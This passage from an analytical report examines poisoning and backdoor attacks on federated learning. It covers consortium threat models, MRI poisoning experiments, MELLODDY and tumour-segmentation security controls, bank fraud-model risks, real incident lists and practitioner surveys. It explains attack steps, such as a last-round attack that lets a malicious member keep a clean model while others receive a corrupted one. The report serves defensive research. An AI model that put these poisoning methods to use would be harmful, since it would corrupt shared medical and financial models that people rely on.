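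| Rogue employee | Whatever the job allows, such as labelling scans | Only if the employee runs the training software | The employer's access controls and criminal law |
| Outside intruder | Depends on the systems breached | Requires control of the training software or its credentials | The member's security |
| Compromised supplier | Possible through data-preparation software | Possible at every member that runs the supplier's training software | Code review and signed software |
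| Honest error | Wrong labels, units or scanner settings | Possible through a software fault | Data checks and testing |

The argument that contracts deter poisoning is weakest in the case of a rogue employee. A technician who prepares scans can mislabel them without hacking anything, and the hospital may not know it is breaking its agreement.

A compromised software supplier could do more harm than any single malicious member. Consortium members often run the same training software, so one malicious version could make all of their updates malicious. Robust aggregation would then have no honest majority to rely on.

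Errors can cause the same damage as sabotage without any motive. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a defense cannot distinguish an untargeted attack from a system failure that corrupts updates. Even a consortium that considers sabotage far-fetched therefore has a reason to protect its model, since a member might export its data in the wrong units.

Shejwalkar and colleagues give no incident rates to support their judgement that attacks on members are unlikely. Statistics on insiders in health care or finance could show how often employees abuse their access, but they would be a poor estimate of how often employees poison training data, because an employee who reads a celebrity's medical record needs different access and has a different motive from one who corrupts a training set.

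Even with a reliable rate of malicious insiders, the risk would depend on the size of the consortium. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation had a 1 percent chance per year of an insider able and willing to poison its contribution. The chance of at least one such insider would be about 5 percent in a group of five and 39 percent in a group of 50. However, each member of the larger group would have only a tenth of the influence, so an attempt would be more likely but less damaging.

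### Experiments with a few members

The experiment closest to the five-hospital example involved four medical centres. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns MRI scans of the brain into synthetic CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. The four centres had data from 79 patients in total, and all of them took part in each of the 20 training rounds. A fifth centre supplied data from 23 patients for testing.

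One centre at a time trained on corrupted scans. If x is the original scan and n is random noise with the same mean and spread, the corrupted version was

(1 − γ) · x + γ · n

with γ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At γ = 1, nothing of the original remained. Under high noise, plain averaging made the shared model unusable. Taking the median of each parameter restored most of its performance in most cases, but substantial damage remained for some combinations of centres.

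This shows that poisoned data can do harm in a cross-silo system, even when only one centre in four is bad and the attacker does not forge an update. The heaviest noise would be obvious to anyone who looked at the scans, but the other centres cannot look at them. Raggio and colleagues found that the median helped less consistently against weak noise (γ = 0.1), which may resemble ordinary differences between scanners. In radiotherapy, small errors in a synthetic scan could carry over into the calculated dose.

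Other results are suggestive but less direct. *Secure yet fragile* reports backdoor success rates of up to 99.93 and 100 percent on two sets of tissue images under plain averaging, so medical images offer no natural protection. One method that keeps part of the model local to each client reduced success to zero on a set of organ scans but remained highly vulnerable on one of the tissue sets. The review *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks* describes a more encouraging test with ten clients, on chest X-rays and skin images. A defense that suppresses updates far from the others outperformed the alternatives when up to half of the clients were faulty.

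Some attacks that looked unrealistic for phones are more plausible in a consortium. The sunglasses and stop-sign backdoors of Herath and colleagues needed two of eight clients, so they would take two colluding members or one supplier that serves both. The attack of Fenaux and colleagues, with one client in 20, is less plausible because the attacker must see the honest updates first, and a consortium member normally sees only the combined result after the round is over.

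The percentage of malicious clients can mislead on its own, though. Against SignGuard, a defense that filters updates by their size and the signs of their entries, the attack in *XFED* had an impact of 22 points with 5 percent of clients malicious and 73 points with 20 percent. One malicious member would make up the same shares of a consortium of 20 and a consortium of five. But the simulation had 10,000 clients and chose 100 per round, so at 20 percent the server received about 20 malicious updates per round. Filtering those is a different problem from filtering a single outlier among five updates.

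### What real consortia guard against

Real consortia put more effort into keeping data secret than into checking whether it is genuine. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented example, MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies trained shared models to predict the effects of molecules. The companies treated their data as trade secrets. They assumed members would follow the protocol but might try to learn each other's secrets, so they left poisoning out of their detailed risk analysis.

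They gave two reasons. Auditors and members had checked the software, and a company that corrupted its data could harm its own model more than the others'. It would therefore have no real incentive to poison a model it needed. Dieckmann and Göller, in *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, do name poisoning as a feasible attack. Their account explains how the consortium controlled its software:

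1. Before each yearly run, an outside firm reviewed the design and code and tried to break into the platform.
2. Engineers fixed the problems, and the firm tested the fixes.
3. The companies voted on whether to proceed, and at least six of the ten had to agree.

At least three companies also had to review any later change to the code. These controls give strong protection against a compromised supplier or a member that alters its training software. They give little protection against false data, because each company prepared its own data on its own premises. The shared preparation software checked whether measurements were plausible, but a careful attacker could supply false measurements that pass this check.

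The argument from incentives also has a gap. A rogue employee or intruder may not care whether the company gets a good model. Even a dishonest company could sometimes keep a good one, because it knows what it sent. In the five-hospital example, the attacker sends −54 and receives an average of −10. It can then recover the honest average:

(5 × (−10) + 54)/4 = 1.0

A malicious member that attacks only in the last round can keep the clean model while the others receive the corrupted one. An earlier attack would work less well, because the honest members would continue training from the corrupted model.

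Unlike keyboard users, MELLODDY's members could protect themselves by comparing the shared model with one trained only on their own data and choosing the better model for each task. But the typical gain in classification was only about 4 percent, so if an attack had cancelled it, the companies might have concluded only that the collaboration had not helped. In the last phase, the companies trained on all of their data and had none left to test the result, so a member that waited until then to attack could have avoided the accuracy tests altogether.

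Hiding each member's updates makes such an attack harder to trace. MELLODDY hid them with secure aggregation because an observer who saw one company's update could tell with over 90 percent accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's data. The server could not even read the sum of the updates. Raggio and colleagues found a similar risk with brain scans, which secure aggregation largely removed. But secure aggregation also prevents the server from taking a median or enforcing a norm bound. Oldenhof and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it hard to measure how much each member contributed.

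The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative used data from 71 sites to train a model that outlines brain tumours (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022, *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection*). Of these sites, 49 trained as independent members, alongside public data from an earlier model, so one bad member would have been about 2 percent of clients. The server averaged their models for 73 rounds, on protected hardware meant to keep updates confidential and the computation intact. That hardware guards against a dishonest server, but it does not stop a hospital from sending a bad update.

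Pati and colleagues did have a good check on overall accuracy. They kept six sites out of training and tested the model on those sites' 590 cases, although their aim was to see how well it worked at new sites. They also chose the final model from all the rounds, so a late attack would not necessarily have ruined the result. A backdoor on a rare kind of scan could still have passed the test.

The initiative's software, OpenFL, can protect the members' side too. According to *OpenFL* (Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues, 2021), all members agree on a training plan in advance and identify themselves with certificates. Protected hardware can then prove that a member is running the agreed code. Intel, which developed the software with the University of Pennsylvania, warns that a malicious member could change the training code to poison the model. The hardware check addresses that threat, but it doesn't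 prevent a member from training on data with false labels.

The initiative's latest competition is moving to another platform, NVIDIA FLARE, according to *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026). NVIDIA's security documentation covers identity, each site's own access policies, encrypted communication and audit trails of commands and training events. It does not list poisoning among its main areas, and it leaves data cleaning to each site. Logs could help investigators find out who started a suspicious job, but they would not show that a technician had swapped labels beforehand. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* adds that there is usually no specific data use agreement, because the data never leaves its owner. Members may still have a broader collaboration agreement, but it may not cover the quality of their data.

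Banks have more reason to expect deliberate poisoning, because criminals would profit from a fraud detector that overlooks one kind of payment. Swift (2025), the bank-owned payment messaging network, reported a trial with 13 financial institutions. A model trained on artificial transactions from all of them was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. One bank would make up 7.7 percent of such a group. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe a design in which Swift manages a server on protected hardware and uses secure aggregation to hide which bank sent what. They discuss privacy at length but not poisoning.

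The trial used synthetic data, so criminals could not influence it. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions, in which an attacker may not need an insider. Criminals with ordinary accounts could make many payments that follow a chosen pattern. If the banks failed to recognise these payments as fraud, the model would learn to treat the pattern as normal. The 50-silo experiment suggests that a few such customers would not lower overall accuracy, but it did not test whether they could hide one type of fraud.

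## Incident records, practitioner surveys and the case for research priority

Fraudsters would have a clear motive to poison a model that banks train together. Yet two public lists of real poisoning attacks include none on a federated system.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names three real cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. The other list is part of ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of one entry, *Poison Training Data*, lists Tay and VirusTotal as incidents. It also lists one exercise, in which researchers showed that an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison ten popular datasets.

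These lists overlap and are incomplete. NIST and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, both took the VirusTotal case from ATLAS. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the copied entry omits at least one that concerns poisoning. The security company Trend Micro submitted that case, which involved a model hosted in the cloud.

The lists also differ on what counts as a real attack. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, includes web dataset poisoning among prominent real-world cases, though its example appears to be the same research that ATLAS classes as an exercise. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, and gives training data poisoning the higher rating of "realized". The evidence in these lists still supports only a "feasible" rating for poisoning a deployed federated model.

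### How much the lack of reports proves

Let p be the chance, before anyone checks the records, that an attacker has poisoned a deployed federated system. Let q be the chance that such an attack would become public. If the records contain no case, the chance falls to

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose p is 20 percent. If 90 percent of attacks became public, finding no report would lower the chance to about 2 percent. If only 10 percent did, the chance would still be about 18 percent.

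There are good reasons to think q is low. Tay's offensive posts were public, McAfee's researchers uncovered the VirusTotal case by comparing the submitted files, and Google could see which emails users had reported as legitimate. A keyboard company that uses secure aggregation has no such evidence and could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

A company that discovered an attack could restore an earlier model without telling the public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected only 32 AI security incidents and found that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and the application. Some reports circulate privately, for example through MITRE's (2024) scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised incident data. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe shared reporting of AI incidents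 as still emerging.

The value of q also depends on the attack. If poisoning had made a popular keyboard's suggestions useless, millions of people would have noticed. The lack of reports is therefore fair evidence against sabotage on that scale, but it is very weak evidence against a backdoor that affects only a rare phrase.

### Analogies from spam filters, ratings and chatbots

People do poison other systems that learn from data the public submits. The cases in this table are only analogies, because the attackers sent data to a central service and did not take part in federated training.

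| Target | What the attackers did | Likely aim | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Reported spam as legitimate | Get more spam delivered | At least four large attempts in a few months |
| CNN's app, 2017 | Left one-star ratings | Lower its ranking | Thousands of ratings |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Submitted many variants of one ransomware family | Make security tools misclassify it | Many files in a short time |
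| Tay, 2016 | Sent it abusive messages | Make it abusive | A coordinated group; Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours |

The Gmail and CNN cases come from *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) by Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research. NIST places the Gmail attacks closer to 2016 and describes attackers sending millions of emails, so the two accounts may cover different campaigns.

None of these reports gives the number of user accounts the attackers controlled. If each person could rate CNN's app only once, thousands of ratings would mean thousands of participants. That is more than the 830 people who make up 0.1 percent of the population for Gboard's Portuguese model, though each person would have to do more in a keyboard campaign.

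The spammers' motive is the easiest to explain, because the filter kept them from making money. A next-word model does not do that to anyone, so federated fraud detectors and spam filters are probably more attractive targets than keyboards. Shejwalkar and colleagues' suggestion that a company might sabotage a competitor is also plausible, since Bursztein shows a black-market post that discusses how to use Google's feedback systems against a rival.

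Google's Bursztein recommends simple defenses against such attacks. He advises operators to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, compare each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and require correct answers on a fixed test set before launch. A federated server can clip updates, which has a similar effect to limiting examples, but the other two checks are harder for an operator that cannot see its users' data.

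NIST notes that in all three of its cases the attackers acted after the model's first release and relied on it continuing to learn. Someone attacking a keyboard model would have to wait much longer than Tay's attackers to see a result.

### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reached a public list. The three below cover machine learning in general.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, the next most common answer. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) The researchers suggest that the fame of the Tay chatbot may explain the result. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so the ranking is better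 evidence of what organisations worry about than of what they have experienced.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners directly about their experience. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 24 of 139 respondents (17.3 percent) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Many of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches. Five described attacks on machine learning itself, including two poisoning attacks. One of these two descriptions gave few details. In the other, employees of a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, fearing that automation would replace them. A hospital technician labelling data for a federated learning consortium could do the same.

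Another respondent described a malware detector that got worse because one family of malware dominated its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, not an attack.

The most common reason respondents gave for considering poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders could not reach their training data. That reason does not apply to cross-device federated learning, where the training data comes from the public.

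Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that outsiders could not access the training data in 71.6 percent of cases, while the data was publicly accessible in 6.6 percent. The researchers compared the answers with an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the data. Fewer than 11 percent of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. Most used either very little public data or a great deal.

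Unrealistic attackers are therefore a problem in poisoning research generally, but the mismatch with practice is different in federated learning. Most companies in the survey gave outsiders no access to their data. A company training a keyboard model lets almost anyone contribute, and is protected because each person's share is small.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many published attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a parameter would affect a model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which attackers computed gradients and found none. They also examined phishing pages that a commercial detector was unsure about. According to NIST's summary, they identified 100 pages whose makers had tried to fool the detector with simple methods such as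 cropping, masking and blurring images.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and that researchers should measure those resources more realistically. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Counting queries therefore missed the time people spent. The researchers found 88 papers on attacks on machine learning and defenses against them at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

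Research on federated learning has a similar gap when it counts malicious clients without estimating what they would cost an attacker. *Fake or Compromised?* is an exception. The argument about cheap methods also suggests that some attackers would bypass federated training altogether, since someone who can overwrite a finished model doesn't need to control any phones. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed online stores of packaged software, 70 percent of which allowed outsiders to change their contents.

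But the argument about gradients applies less well to federated learning, because every genuine client computes gradients as part of training. An attacker can repeatedly type a false phrase without doing any mathematics, and the phone turns the text into an update. Apruzzese and colleagues mostly studied attacks on finished models, and they answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

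### NIST's assessment

NIST discusses federated learning mainly under model poisoning. It says attacks that lower accuracy are effective but usually require the attacker to control a large percentage of clients, which it doesn't quantify. This requirement fits the results for servers that clip updates, but not those for servers that use plain averaging.

NIST states that most backdoors disappear unless compromised clients take part regularly, though backdoors last longer in the parameters that the model uses least. It also cautions that determined attackers can evade robust aggregation rules by designing updates to satisfy them. Clipping and differential privacy help to some extent, but they do not stop every attack and usually reduce accuracy, although clipping alone reduced it only slightly in BackFed's tests.

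NIST also says that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Federated learning gives every participant a little of that control by design, so this obstacle is lower than in a system that trains on a company's private data.

### Where should research effort go?

Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to prioritise the most likely threats. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues from ATLAS case studies that operators can manage most risks without making the model itself robust. Applied to federated learning, this reasoning favours clipping, better enrolment checks and realistic tests over resource-intensive aggregation rules designed for systems where 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious.

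The Gmail case supports this view, since the measures Google recommends after repeated large attacks are inexpensive. However, nobody has measured how much more good the same research effort would do elsewhere, and researchers cannot always redirect it. A university team can simulate a new aggregation rule, but Google and Apple control the enrolment systems that most need testing. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves found it hard to locate real systems open to security research. Researchers can still run realistic simulations, since BackFed's tweet collection is already large enough to test the sceptics' ceilings.

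Defenders of the existing research can argue, as Cao and Gong do, that security has to consider the worst case. The history of other defenses gives this argument some support. NIST reports that researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and later defeated 13 more defenses, and it warns against evaluating defenses only on weak attackers.

That history is a reason to assume a skilled attacker, but not necessarily one with millions of phones. An attacker with 0.01 percent of clients could still know the clipping threshold, choose the rarest words and plan every update in advance. Testing a defense against that attacker would be a worst-case analysis with a realistic limit on resources. In a consortium of five, a single malicious member makes up 20 percent of the group, which is a realistic threat, so research on robust aggregation is useful there if researchers test the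 methods on groups of that size.

Another argument for continuing the research is that federated learning will spread to operators with less expertise than Google. Interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues make this concern credible. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems from attack. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries were already safe against such attacks, and one organisation said it expected its cloud provider to supply robust algorithms.

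Operators who rely on their software to protect them will probably keep its default settings. A new aggregation rule would not help them unless a platform adopted it, and few of the platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offer even the existing ones. Persuading platforms to clip updates on the server by default would probably protect more of these operators.

Some would also argue that defenses from poisoning research keep today's systems safe. Research did anticipate the attacks on Gmail's spam filter that Bursztein describes. Almost ten years earlier, in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and they proposed two defenses. Bursztein does not say whether Google drew on their work.

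The claim is weaker for federated learning, since Gboard adopted clipping to protect privacy. But poisoning research, such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work on model replacement, gives operators a reason to enforce the clipping limit on the server as well as on the phone.
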